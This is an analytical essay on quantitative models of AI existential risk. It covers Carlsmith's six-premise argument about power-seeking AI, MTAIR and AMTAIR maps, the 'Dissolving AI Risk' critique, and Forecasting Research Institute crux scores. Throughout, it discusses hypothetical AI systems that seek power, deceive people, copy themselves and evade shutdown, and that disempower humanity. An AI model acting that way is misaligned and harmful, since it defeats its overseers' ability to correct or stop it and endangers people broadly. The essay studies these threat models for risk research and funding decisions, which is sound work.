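What the chain can't show is how much agency matters. Suppose each step affects only the next one. If $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are the amounts by which agency raises the probability of an attempt, an attempt raises that of a fast takeoff, and a fast takeoff raises that of catastrophe, then

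$$P(\text{catastrophe}\mid\text{agent})-P(\text{catastrophe}\mid\text{not an agent})=d_1\,d_2\,d_3$$

If the three amounts are 60, 50 and 30 percentage points, agency raises the probability of catastrophe by 9 points. If each is 20 points, the map looks the same, but agency raises the probability by only 0.8 points.

### The unfinished second stage

The MTAIR team planned to fill in these numbers in a second stage. Experts would estimate the probability of each hypothesis for every combination of answers to the hypotheses that feed directly into it. This would turn the map into a Bayesian network, which is like an influence diagram without decisions. The probability of any complete set of answers $x_1,\dots,x_n$ is then

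$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid\text{answers to the nodes with arrows into }i)$$

The software would calculate results by simulation. In each run, it would start with the upstream questions and draw answers at random, weighted by the experts' probabilities, until it reached catastrophe or safety. After thousands of runs, the share that ended in catastrophe would be the estimated risk. Users could replace the experts' probabilities with their own and see how the results changed. They could also test how faster improvement in computer hardware would change the value of an alignment strategy.

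Collecting the estimates takes a lot of work. A yes-or-no hypothesis with three yes-or-no hypotheses feeding into it needs eight probabilities, and one with five needs 32. Few experts know enough about hardware, neuroscience and alignment to give estimates for the whole map, so the team would also have to combine estimates from people who disagree about how the parts fit together.

The team didn't get far with this stage. In *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the eighth post in the series, the team was still asking readers what would be useful and how to proceed. Englander told a reader that the team hadn't yet got to much of the quantitative part or the formal collection of expert estimates. The abstract of the project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes an initial version of the software that "can incorporate" probabilities,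 but doesn't mention a set of expert estimates. Apart from a numerical demonstration based on an argument by Carlsmith, the project mainly produced the qualitative map.

### Finding cruxes on a map without numbers

A map without numbers can still help find where a disagreement starts. Suppose two researchers disagree about whether to insist on proof of safety before anyone launches an AGI. They can follow the arrows upstream until they reach a hypothesis they disagree about even though they agree about everything that feeds into it. That hypothesis is a good candidate for a double crux. If they find no such hypothesis, they probably disagree about what an arrow means or how strong it is.

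A map also shows which disputes affect many conclusions. On Cottier and Shah's map, agency bears on how hard it would be to notice a failure in advance, whether AI competes with people economically and how much proof of safety developers need. Resolving the dispute about agency would therefore affect several other debates, which is a reason to look at it first. But a hypothesis with ten weak arrows can matter less than one with a single strong arrow, and some hypotheses may have more arrows only because mapmakers draw more around the subjects they know best.

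A map can at most identify candidates for belief cruxes. To know whether agency is a decision crux, a funder would also need to know what each grant costs and how much it would help both if AGI is an agent and if it isn't. MTAIR's nodes for research agendas are a step in that direction, because they link some possible actions to the hypotheses those actions depend on. But the nodes don't include a budget or what the funder would otherwise do with the money.

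### Extracting maps with language models

A map that takes a team years to draw can go out of date before anyone uses it. In a master's thesis in philosophy and economics, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) tried to speed up the mapping with AMTAIR, a system that uses language models such as GPT-4 and Claude to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks.

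In AMTAIR, a language model first lists the claims in a text and indents each cause under its effect. A person can check this outline before the language model adds numbers. Ordinary software turns the outline into questions, one for each probability that the final network needs. The language model answers them with the writer's own figures where there are any, and otherwise infers numbers from the wording. The software then builds a network that users can explore on screen. Unlike MTAIR's arrows, AMTAIR's are supposed to represent causes, and a planner needs causal arrows to predict the effects of a policy.

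The *AMTAIR* chapter on how the system works begins with a toy example about wet grass. In the example text, people usually don't run the sprinkler when it rains. The network gives a 1% chance that the sprinkler is on in the rain, which is a very strong reading of "usually". It also gives a 20% chance of rain, although the text includes no figure. Someone who saw only the finished network couldn't tell which numbers came from the writer.

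Meyer then applied the system to a long paper by Carlsmith about power-seeking AI. The result had 23 nodes, 29 arrows and more than 100 probability questions. Meyer reports that the conversion took minutes, while an expert might need days to do it by hand.

Simple arithmetic reveals errors in both networks. In the toy example, given the other numbers, the sprinkler should be on 32% of the time and the grass wet 45% of the time, but the output swaps these two figures. In the Carlsmith network, AI has a 20.8% chance of permanently disempowering humanity, which leads to an existential catastrophe 95% of the time. The probability of catastrophe should therefore be about 20%, but the network gives it as 5%.

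An error of that size can change a decision. In Meyer's example, a law that requires safety certification before anyone deploys an AI lowers the risk from about 5% to 1.2%, a reduction of about 4 percentage points. The same proportional reduction from 20% would be about 15 points. A funder who could instead remove 8 points of existential risk from pandemics should support the law only if the higher figure is right.

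### How accurate are the extracted maps?

*The Validation Frontier*, an appendix to the thesis, reports that in tests, AMTAIR's outlines of well-structured arguments had an F1 score of 0.75 to 0.80. (F1 combines the share of correct items a system finds with the share of its items that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.) Performance was about 20% worse on informal blog posts. AMTAIR's probabilities were within 15 percentage points of expert estimates in 70% of cases.

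These scores are hard to rely on because the appendix doesn't say how many texts they come from. The main chapter lists comprehensive testing as future work and describes what a test "would likely" find. It also reports that AMTAIR processed a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen in under two minutes, but another appendix, *Bucknall Case Study*, only predicts how AMTAIR would handle the paper.

The comparison between human readers is more informative. Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer, who both have experience in formal logic, independently mapped the Bucknall paper, which is about how current AI could contribute to existential risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. This took each of them four to six hours. Their maps had the same main causes, but some of their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. Across the texts they mapped, they agreed on about 85% of the main causal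 relationships, but their probabilities had a correlation of only about 0.6, since even careful readers have to guess the probabilities that a writer doesn't give.

Two maps can agree on the main causes and still differ in ways that matter to a planner. Meyer describes two possible maps of a short passage, which argues that advanced AI will probably seek resources and try to preserve itself, and that this could be catastrophic without careful alignment. One map is a single chain from advanced AI, through its unaligned goals, to catastrophe. The other has a separate node for failed alignment. Both are reasonable, but only the second gives a funder of alignment research an obvious node to connect a grant to.

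AMTAIR tends to miss connections that a writer leaves unstated. In the chapter *Discussion*, Meyer gives the example of a writer who says that alignment may be possible with current methods but that economic incentives make technical solutions insufficient. AMTAIR might extract the two claims without linking them. This is a serious fault in a tool for finding cruxes, because the missing link is the reason a funder might choose policy over research. Meyer recommends that people review the output, and argues that the realistic alternative to an imperfect map is usually no map.

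*Why They Disagree* (2025) maps arguments by breaking three debates about AI into numbered premises and classifying each disagreement. In the debate about existential risk, Yann LeCun argues that gradual development and countermeasures will keep AI manageable. The other side replies that an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance. The disagreement is therefore partly factual, about whether past success with countermeasures is good evidence about a catastrophe that nobody could recover from.

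In a debate about AI companions, by contrast, the speakers disagreed less about what AI would do than about what human connection is and whether an artificial version can count. More accurate forecasts wouldn't settle that disagreement, and a map made only of hypotheses about the future couldn't represent it.

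## Multiplying probabilities along a path to catastrophe

The MTAIR team's map needed more probabilities than anyone had time to estimate, but a single path through it needs only a few. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke one path to catastrophe into six premises and assigned a probability to each.

The path involves what he calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. It makes plans using a model of the world that accurately represents what the system could gain from power over people. The premises all concern the period up to 2070.

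| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines: people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
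| 5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each estimate assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so the probability of the whole path is

$$0.65\times0.80\times0.40\times0.65\times0.40\times0.95\approx0.051$$

Carlsmith gave alignment difficulty a probability of only 40% because a system doesn't have to be perfectly aligned as long as it behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and training might remove most visible power-seeking. For disempowerment, he pointed out that $1 trillion is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than the end of human control. But he also thought a world that had let things get that far would be in serious trouble.

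He treated these numbers as rough. Using low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. The product also leaves out some routes to the same catastrophe. For example, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

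### Finding the premise people disagree about

Halving the probability of any premise halves the product. The best way to find out why two people's totals differ is therefore to compare their probabilities for each premise as ratios instead of subtracting them.

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked twelve reviewers for their own probabilities. The reviewers included Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, and Leopold Aschenbrenner.

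| Premise | Kokotajlo | Aschenbrenner | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 77% | 25% | 3.1 |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 1.1 |
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 40% | 1.9 |
| High-impact failures | 90% | 65% | 1.4 |
| Disempowerment | 95% | 20% | 4.8 |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Product | 44% | 0.5% | 84 |

The biggest belief crux between Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo is disempowerment. If they swapped answers to that premise and kept the rest of their own, Aschenbrenner's total would rise from 0.5% to 2.5% and Kokotajlo's would fall from 44% to 9%. Aschenbrenner thought it would be fairly easy to correct misbehaving AI unless it improved very suddenly or many systems worked together to deceive people. Kokotajlo thought that if AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, people would very probably fail to stop it.

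The second-biggest crux was timelines, but AI has advanced so quickly since then that 25% by 2070 now looks far too low. If both men put the timelines premise at 100%, their totals would be 57% and 2%, which still differ by a factor of 27.

The philosopher David Thorstad gave by far the lowest total, about 0.00002%. He put disempowerment at 0.5%, compared with Kokotajlo's 95%, and alignment difficulty at 0.1%, compared with Kokotajlo's 75%. The gap in percentage points is larger for disempowerment, but alignment difficulty is the bigger crux because the probabilities are multiplied, and Kokotajlo's answer is 750 times Thorstad's on alignment difficulty and 190 times his on disempowerment. Adopting Kokotajlo's answer on alignment difficulty alone would raise Thorstad's total only to about 0.02%. Adopting both answers would raise it to about 3%.

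Thorstad still disputes the reasoning behind the third premise. Some argue that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that none of the leading defences of this claim establishes a version strong enough to support the argument for catastrophe. The ratio of 750 is more useful than the factor of two million between two people's totals because it points to this specific philosophical dispute.

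Similar totals can also hide large disagreements. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith compared his answers with those of superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. Their median total was 1%, a fifth of his original figure, but they gave higher probabilities than he did to the first three premises. They were far more optimistic about what would happen next, and put disempowerment at 5% where he had put it at 40%. They also put the final premise at only 40%, but Carlsmith considered that premise largely a question of ethics, which more accurate forecasts wouldn't settle.

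This method assumes that someone can change their mind about one premise without changing it about the others, which is often false. Learning that alignment is very hard might make Aschenbrenner less confident that aligned AI could help people contain misaligned AI, which would raise his estimate for disempowerment too.

### A model with sliders

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023), part of the MTAIR project, turns Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model. It uses Analytica, a program that displays models as influence diagrams and lets users click through to the calculations. Users set a slider for each premise and see the product change. They can also load the estimates of any reviewer, or of several at once, and choose how much weight to give each.

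The model also includes "outside-view" arguments, which rely on how similar claims have fared instead of the details of a path. One compares AI to a new species that might displace humans, as humans displaced other animals. The others concern the track records of past predictions of doom, futurists in general, and predictions about transformative technologies, and whether this century is likely to be the most important in history. Users judge how strongly these arguments suggest catastrophe, then choose how much weight to give them relative to Carlsmith's premises.

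Suppose the premises give a 9% probability of catastrophe and the outside view gives 3%. If the premises count three times as much, a simple weighted average is 7.5%. Participants in a workshop on the model preferred equal weights, which would give 6%. The choice of weights can therefore be a belief crux even for two people who agree about all six premises. Averaging in the outside view can also count the same doubt twice, because Carlsmith had already tried to allow for such considerations when he chose his probabilities.

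Martin and colleagues call the model's most unusual feature meta-uncertainty. AI experts often disagree as widely as 15% versus 80%, which meteorologists rarely do about the chance of rain. The model can therefore give each premise a distribution that reflects how widely the reviewers' answers vary, instead of a single number. The distribution is a bell curve over the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1. The software then draws a random value for each premise, multiplies the six values and repeats this many times.

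This produces several different summaries of the same reviewers. The table includes two more, which come straight from the reviewers' published totals.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 9.15% | Described as the reviewers' median, but close to the product of their median answers to the separate premises |
| About 3% | The median of the twelve reviewers' own totals |
| About 17% | The mean of those totals |
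| Below 1% | The median of the fitted distribution |
| 27% | The level that the fitted distribution exceeds 5% of the time |

Three of the twelve reviewers (25%) put the risk above 27%, but Martin and colleagues read the last figure as meaning that about 5% of experts do. The software draws an answer for each premise separately, so it might combine Kokotajlo's answer on alignment with Thorstad's on disempowerment. Reviewers who are pessimistic about one premise tend to be pessimistic about others, so their totals are more extreme than the simulated ones. I wouldn't use the last two rows to summarise what the reviewers believe, because they mix different reviewers' answers.

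### Does uncertainty make AI less dangerous?

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates, who posts as Froolow, used a similar method to argue that AI is probably less dangerous than most people in the field think. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's premises that assumed someone would build AGI. Multiplying their average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control. When asked for that probability directly, respondents gave an average of 23.2%.

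Bates then picked one person's answer to each premise at random, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this thousands of times. Most results were below 3%. Bates gave 1.6% as the best single estimate, using a kind of average that very low values pull down sharply. The original essay's conclusion was that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%.

A smaller example shows where the low numbers come from. Suppose catastrophe requires two premises to be true and you give each a probability of 50%. The product is 25%. Now suppose you think the right probability for each premise is either 10% or 90%, with equal chances, and that the two are independent. The four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their mean is still 25%.

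The mean stays the same because of a general rule about products:

$$E[xy]=E[x]\,E[y]+\operatorname{cov}(x,y)$$

Here $E$ is the mean and $\operatorname{cov}(x,y)$ is the covariance, which is positive if $x$ and $y$ tend to be high together. If the premises are independent, the covariance is zero, so the mean of the product equals the product of the means, no matter how wide the uncertainty is.

The same thing happens in the Analytica model. Starting from Carlsmith's original estimates, Martin and colleagues widened the distribution for every premise. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moved. (It fell slightly because they held the median of each premise constant instead of its mean.)

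An expected-value decision should use the mean. In the two-premise example, a grant that removes a tenth of the risk would remove 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 or 8.1 percentage points, which averages 2.5, a tenth of the mean risk. A funder who used the median would expect only 0.9 points and might turn down a good grant.

Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we haven't found other civilisations. It works well there because they wanted to know how likely it is that our galaxy contains *no* other civilisation we could contact, and wide uncertainty makes that more likely even if the average number of civilisations is large. With AI, the uncertain quantity is already a probability, so your overall probability of catastrophe is its average. If you think the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, that average is 25%.

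Covariance makes the low estimate even less convincing. If the two premises in the example are always both 10% or both 90%, the product is 1% or 81% and the mean rises to 41%. Bates's survey shows a similar effect. Multiplying each person's own answers gave a mean of about 17.3%, but mixing different people's answers gave about 9.6%, because it separated the high probabilities that pessimists gave across questions. Bates told a commenter that correlations might be lowering the result by about 50%, but didn't think this invalidated the approach, since the estimates were so uncertain anyway.

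Bates is still right that funders may want different plans if the risk is 1% than if it is 81%, and so should pay to find out which it is. Suppose the alternative to the AI grant in the example removes 2 points of some other existential risk. A funder who doesn't know the AI risk should choose the AI grant, which removes 2.5 points on average. A funder who learned the true risk first would choose the AI grant only at 81%, and would remove (2 + 2 + 2 + 8.1)/4 = 3.5 points on average. The spread matters for the value of information if research can tell a funder which case is true, but disagreement among 42 survey respondents doesn't show that it can.

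The essay won a third prize in Open Philanthropy's contest for challenges to its views on AI. Schukraft noted in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries.

### Many things going wrong, or many things going right

Bates's effect also reverses if the argument multiplies the steps to survival instead of the steps to catastrophe. If survival requires six things to go right, wider uncertainty lowers the median chance of survival, so the same reasoning seems to show that AI is more dangerous than people think.

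People tend to avoid extreme answers, so in practice their estimate depends on whether they are asked about the steps towards catastrophe or the conditions for survival. With exact probabilities, both descriptions of the same events should give the same result. Someone who cautiously says 80% to each of six steps towards catastrophe ends up with a 26% chance of catastrophe, but saying 80% to each of six conditions for survival gives a 74% chance of catastrophe.

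Adding steps also lowers the final estimate. A commenter on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* pointed out that you could add dozens of trivial premises, such as that the universe hasn't been destroyed by a change in the vacuum. If you are too modest to give any of them more than 99%, ten of them will cut your estimate by about a tenth.

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. He argues that many groups are trying to build AGI and a mistake by any of them could be fatal, so someone has to build an aligned AGI and use it to end the danger before anyone makes that mistake. Soares also expected governments and companies to respond badly even to clear warnings. He merged Carlsmith's last three premises into one and put the overall probability of catastrophe at more than 77%.

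The other side points out that humanity got through the Cold War without meeting a list of conditions drawn up in advance. People who predict disasters often underestimate how hard others will work to prevent them, partly because a warning of what will happen *unless* someone acts is easy to mistake for a forecast. If people respond to early failures with recalls, regulation and better methods, there are many ways to survive, and catastrophe requires all of them to fail.

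I think the second view is more natural if AI improves gradually and its early failures are visible, and Soares's is more natural if we couldn't recover from the first serious failure. So the disagreement over framing is partly about takeoff speed. Martin and colleagues suggest building both kinds of model and comparing them, or using a version with only three steps: when AGI arrives, whether alignment is hard, and whether a misaligned AGI takes over.

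Carlsmith had tried something similar, restating his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe. He got about 5% each time, but admitted that this was a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. Kokotajlo's answers suggest that the problem is real, because they multiply to 44% but he put the probability of catastrophe at 65%.

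### Adding an action

So far the calculation can only find belief cruxes, because none of the six premises is an action a funder can take. Carlsmith was clear that he wasn't comparing interventions. To find a decision crux, a planner has to add an action and estimate how it changes the probabilities of the premises.

Suppose a funder is choosing among three grants. The first would pay for alignment research, which would cut the probability of the third premise by 10% (from 40% to 36% on Carlsmith's figures). The second would pay for a campaign for a law that helps governments shut down dangerous AI quickly, which would cut the probability of the fifth premise by 15% (from 40% to 34%). The third would remove 1 percentage point of existential risk from pandemics. These effects are invented. The table shows how many percentage points of existential risk each grant would remove, using three people's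 published probabilities for the premises.

| Grant | Aschenbrenner (0.5% risk) | Carlsmith in 2021 (5.1%) | Kokotajlo (44%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 0.05 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Shutdown law | 0.08 | 0.8 | 6.5 |
| Pandemic grant | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three people should prefer the law to the research, although their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of up to 84. The choice between those two grants depends only on which one removes the larger *share* of the risk, so none of the six probabilities is a decision crux for that choice.

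When the pandemic grant is an option, the law is now the better choice only if the risk from AI is above about 6.7%, so Carlsmith's revision from 5% to more than 10% would have changed his choice. Aschenbrenner's biggest belief crux is disempowerment, but adopting Kokotajlo's view of it would bring his total to only 2.5%, so he should still choose the pandemic grant. He would switch to the law if he also adopted Kokotajlo's timelines, which would bring his total to 7.6%.

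The law might also drive AI development to countries with careless companies, which could make high-impact failures more likely. On Carlsmith's figures, the law is no longer better than alignment research if it raises the probability of the fourth premise from 65% to more than about 69%, and it does more harm than good if that probability rises above about 76%. How much development would move abroad is therefore a decision crux, even though it isn't part of the original argument.

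### The oil platforms

Martin and colleagues had a precedent for hoping that a model could settle an argument. Oil companies, fishermen, environmental groups and public agencies had disagreed for decades about what to do with the old oil platforms off southern California. Martin and colleagues report that a model built in Analytica led 20 of 22 organisations to agree on a plan.

That model started with actions. *From controversy to consensus*, by Lumina, the company that built the model, lists the main options: remove the platforms completely, as the original leases required; remove their tops and leave the rest as an artificial reef; or leave them in place for another use. The analysts scored each option on eight things the parties cared about, and people could change the weights to see which option came out best.

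Henrion (2015) describes the method in *A multi-attribute decision analysis for decommissioning offshore oil and gas platforms*. The preferred option depended much less on uncertain facts, such as the cost of removal, than on disagreement about priorities, especially how much it mattered to hold the oil companies strictly to their leases. That value was the main decision crux, so settling it would have done more to resolve the argument than a better cost estimate. Most of the parties turned out to support partial removal.

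Ocean Science Trust, which managed the study, reports that legislators also altered a bill, AB 2503, to reflect some of the analysis's findings. The bill passed almost unanimously. According to the federal Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, it lets California consider partial removal if that would be better for the marine environment than full removal, but it doesn't commit the state to the reefs. Coastkeeper, a conservation group, recalls that some of its colleagues still feared the policy gave oil companies too much credit for building a reef by accident.

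A model of AI risk that includes options and values could help funders in the same way if they actually disagree about priorities. But the Californians also had much better facts, because engineers can estimate the cost of cutting up a platform and divers can count the fish living on it. Nobody can do a comparable check of Carlsmith's fifth premise in time to use the answer.

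## Measuring how much a question would change people's minds

Nobody can check Carlsmith's premises before 2070, but people can already say which earlier events would change their estimates. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% might raise that to 40% if evaluators found before 2030 that AI models could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected many such judgements and scored the questions by how much they would change people's minds.

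A question scores well if one of its possible answers would change the forecast a lot and that answer is reasonably likely. An event that would multiply your estimate by ten is a poor crux if you are almost sure it won't happen.

### The entropy score

Entropy measures how unsure someone is about a yes-or-no outcome. If the outcome has probability $x$, the entropy is

$$H(x)=-x\log_2 x-(1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

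It is zero when the person is certain and reaches its maximum, one bit, at 50%. Suppose your probability of catastrophe is $p$, a crux has probability $q$ of turning out "yes", and your probability would become $p_1$ after a yes and $p_0$ after a no. The value of information is the amount of entropy you expect the answer to remove:

$$\text{VOI}=H(p)-q\,H(p_1)-(1-q)\,H(p_0)$$

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of a catastrophe at 20% and gives a crux a 0.3 probability of resolving yes, which would raise the estimate to 40%. A no must then lower it to (0.2 − 0.3 × 0.4)/0.7, or about 11%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the current one. The crux's score is 0.72 − 0.3 × 0.97 − 0.7 × 0.51, or about 0.07 bits. Learning whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so this crux scores about a tenth of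 the maximum.

The institute usually reports that percentage. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million has very little entropy to reduce, so raw scores would make every question look useless to them.

An appendix to a report by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, gives the scoring rule. It is logarithmic, which means that forecasters score the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened, and a crux is worth the improvement they expect in that score. The gain from moving from $p$ to a new forecast $p'$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

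$$\text{KL}(p'\,\|\,p)=p'\log_2\frac{p'}{p}+(1-p')\log_2\frac{1-p'}{1-p}$$

In the example this is 0.15 bits after a yes and 0.04 after a no, which again averages 0.07.

The choice of scoring rule affects which questions look valuable. Suppose one person's forecast would move from 0.1% to either 0% or 0.2%, and another's from 16.5% to either 15% or 18%, with both outcomes equally likely in each case. If we score forecasts by their squared error, the second person's question is worth 225 times as much as the first's. Under the logarithmic rule, it is worth only about 1.2 times as much. The institute chose the logarithmic rule partly because many of its forecasters gave very low probabilities, and it thinks a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than a rise from 15% to 18%. A funder who counts percentage points of risk might reasonably disagree.

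### Questions that would narrow a disagreement

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them any closer together. The institute therefore has a second measure, the value of discrimination, which scores how far an answer is expected to narrow a disagreement. The disagreement between forecasts $a$ and $b$ is what the first person would gain by adopting the second's forecast if the second were right, plus the same thing the other way round:

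$$D(a,b)=\text{KL}(b\,\|\,a)+\text{KL}(a\,\|\,b)$$

The value of discrimination is the present disagreement minus the expected one:

$$\text{VOD}=D(a,b)-\bar q\,D(a_1,b_1)-(1-\bar q)\,D(a_0,b_0)$$

The subscripts again mark the forecasts after a yes and a no, and $\bar q$ combines the two people's probabilities for the crux by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The two people expect to converge if the value is positive and to move apart if it is negative.

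*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives an example with two forecasters. Alice gives extinction from AI a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Both would put the chance at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and at less than 1% if it didn't. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Finding out whether it happens would remove 99% of their disagreement about extinction.

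The example works only because Alice and Bob disagree about how likely the growth is. Each person's current forecast is an average of their forecasts after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If Alice and Bob gave the answers the same probabilities, the average gap between their forecasts after learning the answer would be at least as large as the gap now. The same is true of the logarithmic measure, because KL divergence is convex. A question can therefore bring people closer together, on average, only if they disagree about how likely each answer is.

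This provides a test of whether a disagreement about 2100 comes from different expectations about the next few years. If it does, a search should find some near-term questions with a high value of discrimination.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute ran such a search in April and May 2023 and published the results in March 2024. The search followed up on a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which the median AI expert gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Some readers thought the superforecasters hadn't understood the arguments, or that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

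The new study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The institute chose the 22 participants because they disagreed. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of the concerned group.

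The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum and held about 35 moderated video calls in pairs. On these calls, each person tried to summarise the other's view before they looked for cruxes. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The institute turned 33 of the best into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and four into questions that people spent about an hour on.

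The median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25% at the start and 20% at the end. The median sceptic moved from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4.

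The table shows five of the highest-scoring questions about events by 2030. Each cell gives, in order, the group's median probability of catastrophe if the answer is yes, the median probability if it is no, and the median score as a share of the maximum. Each median is calculated separately, so the figures in a cell may not describe any one person.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
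| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 6% or 32%; score 2.4% | 0.1% or 0.1%; score 0 |
| Two major powers formally declare war on each other | 40% or 19%; score 2.0% | 0.2% or 0.1%; score 0 |
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild | 25% or 23%; score 1.4% | 1% or 0.1%; score 0.9% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% or 17%; score 0.4% | 1% or 0.02%; score 1.2% |
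| Superforecasters become over 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 25% or 25%; score 0 | 0.75% or 0.19%; score 0.5% |

Each group's best question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. That may be sensible, since a trusted person who changes their mind has probably learned something. But it doesn't help a planner much, because it leaves open what those people would have to learn.

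The question about the evaluators' finding was the only one that scored well with both groups. The institute had in mind ARC Evals, now called METR, which tests whether AI models have dangerous abilities. The median concerned participant put the chance of a yes at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 1%, so the question also meets the condition for narrowing a gap. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected it to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

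Six questions scored zero for the median person in both groups. They included whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year, whether AI would become a partisan issue and whether the US government would require tests before deployment. A claim that sounds important can also score zero because of its wording. Both sides thought it mattered whether AI systems with different aims would all tend to seek power, but four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this by 2030 wouldn't have changed the median person's mind. One participant explained that this wasn't very difficult to demonstrate.

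### Why the best cruxes did so little

The scores are low partly for a mathematical reason. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, since their possible future forecasts must average 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that people who disagree this much are also unlikely to have one question that would settle the disagreement, because if they did, they would probably disagree less already.

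Much of the disagreement also concerned events long after 2030. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance at nearly all economically relevant tasks by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Observations in 2030 will provide little evidence about events as distant as 2450. The groups gave similar probabilities, 40% and 30%, to a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, which included a halving of the population and very low human wellbeing.

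The groups also trusted different kinds of argument. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations and expected the world to change slowly. One reader argued that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, so the concerned participants may not prefer theoretical arguments in general. Another replied that having to rely on such arguments doesn't make them more reliable, and that their failure to persuade forecasters with good track records is strong evidence against them. The second reader has a point about track records, but those records come mostly from questions that resolved within two years.

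People in adversarial collaborations on other subjects rarely abandon their positions either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed past participants on whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% described some change, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. Many said they had come away with a more nuanced view. By the end, the institute's participants could summarise their opponents' arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap.

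### Asking experts for warning signs

In a separate project, the institute tried to find better questions by interviewing people one at a time. McCaslin and colleagues spoke to 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability of extinction from AI by 2100, then described an event that was at least 10% likely to happen by about 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. Assuming that event had happened, they named a second, later warning sign, and then usually a third. The institute calls the result a conditional tree. Staff turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to resolve.

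Eight superforecasters, who had all taken part in the adversarial collaboration as sceptics or otherwise, spent about a minute on each question. They then spent around 20 minutes on each of a smaller set, and the institute compared 13 of the new questions with ten popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The table shows the best questions from each group.

| Question | Mean share of maximum |
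|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response does little to prevent a repeat | 6.3% |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their money, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 1.6% |
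| Best popular question: OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | 0.3% |

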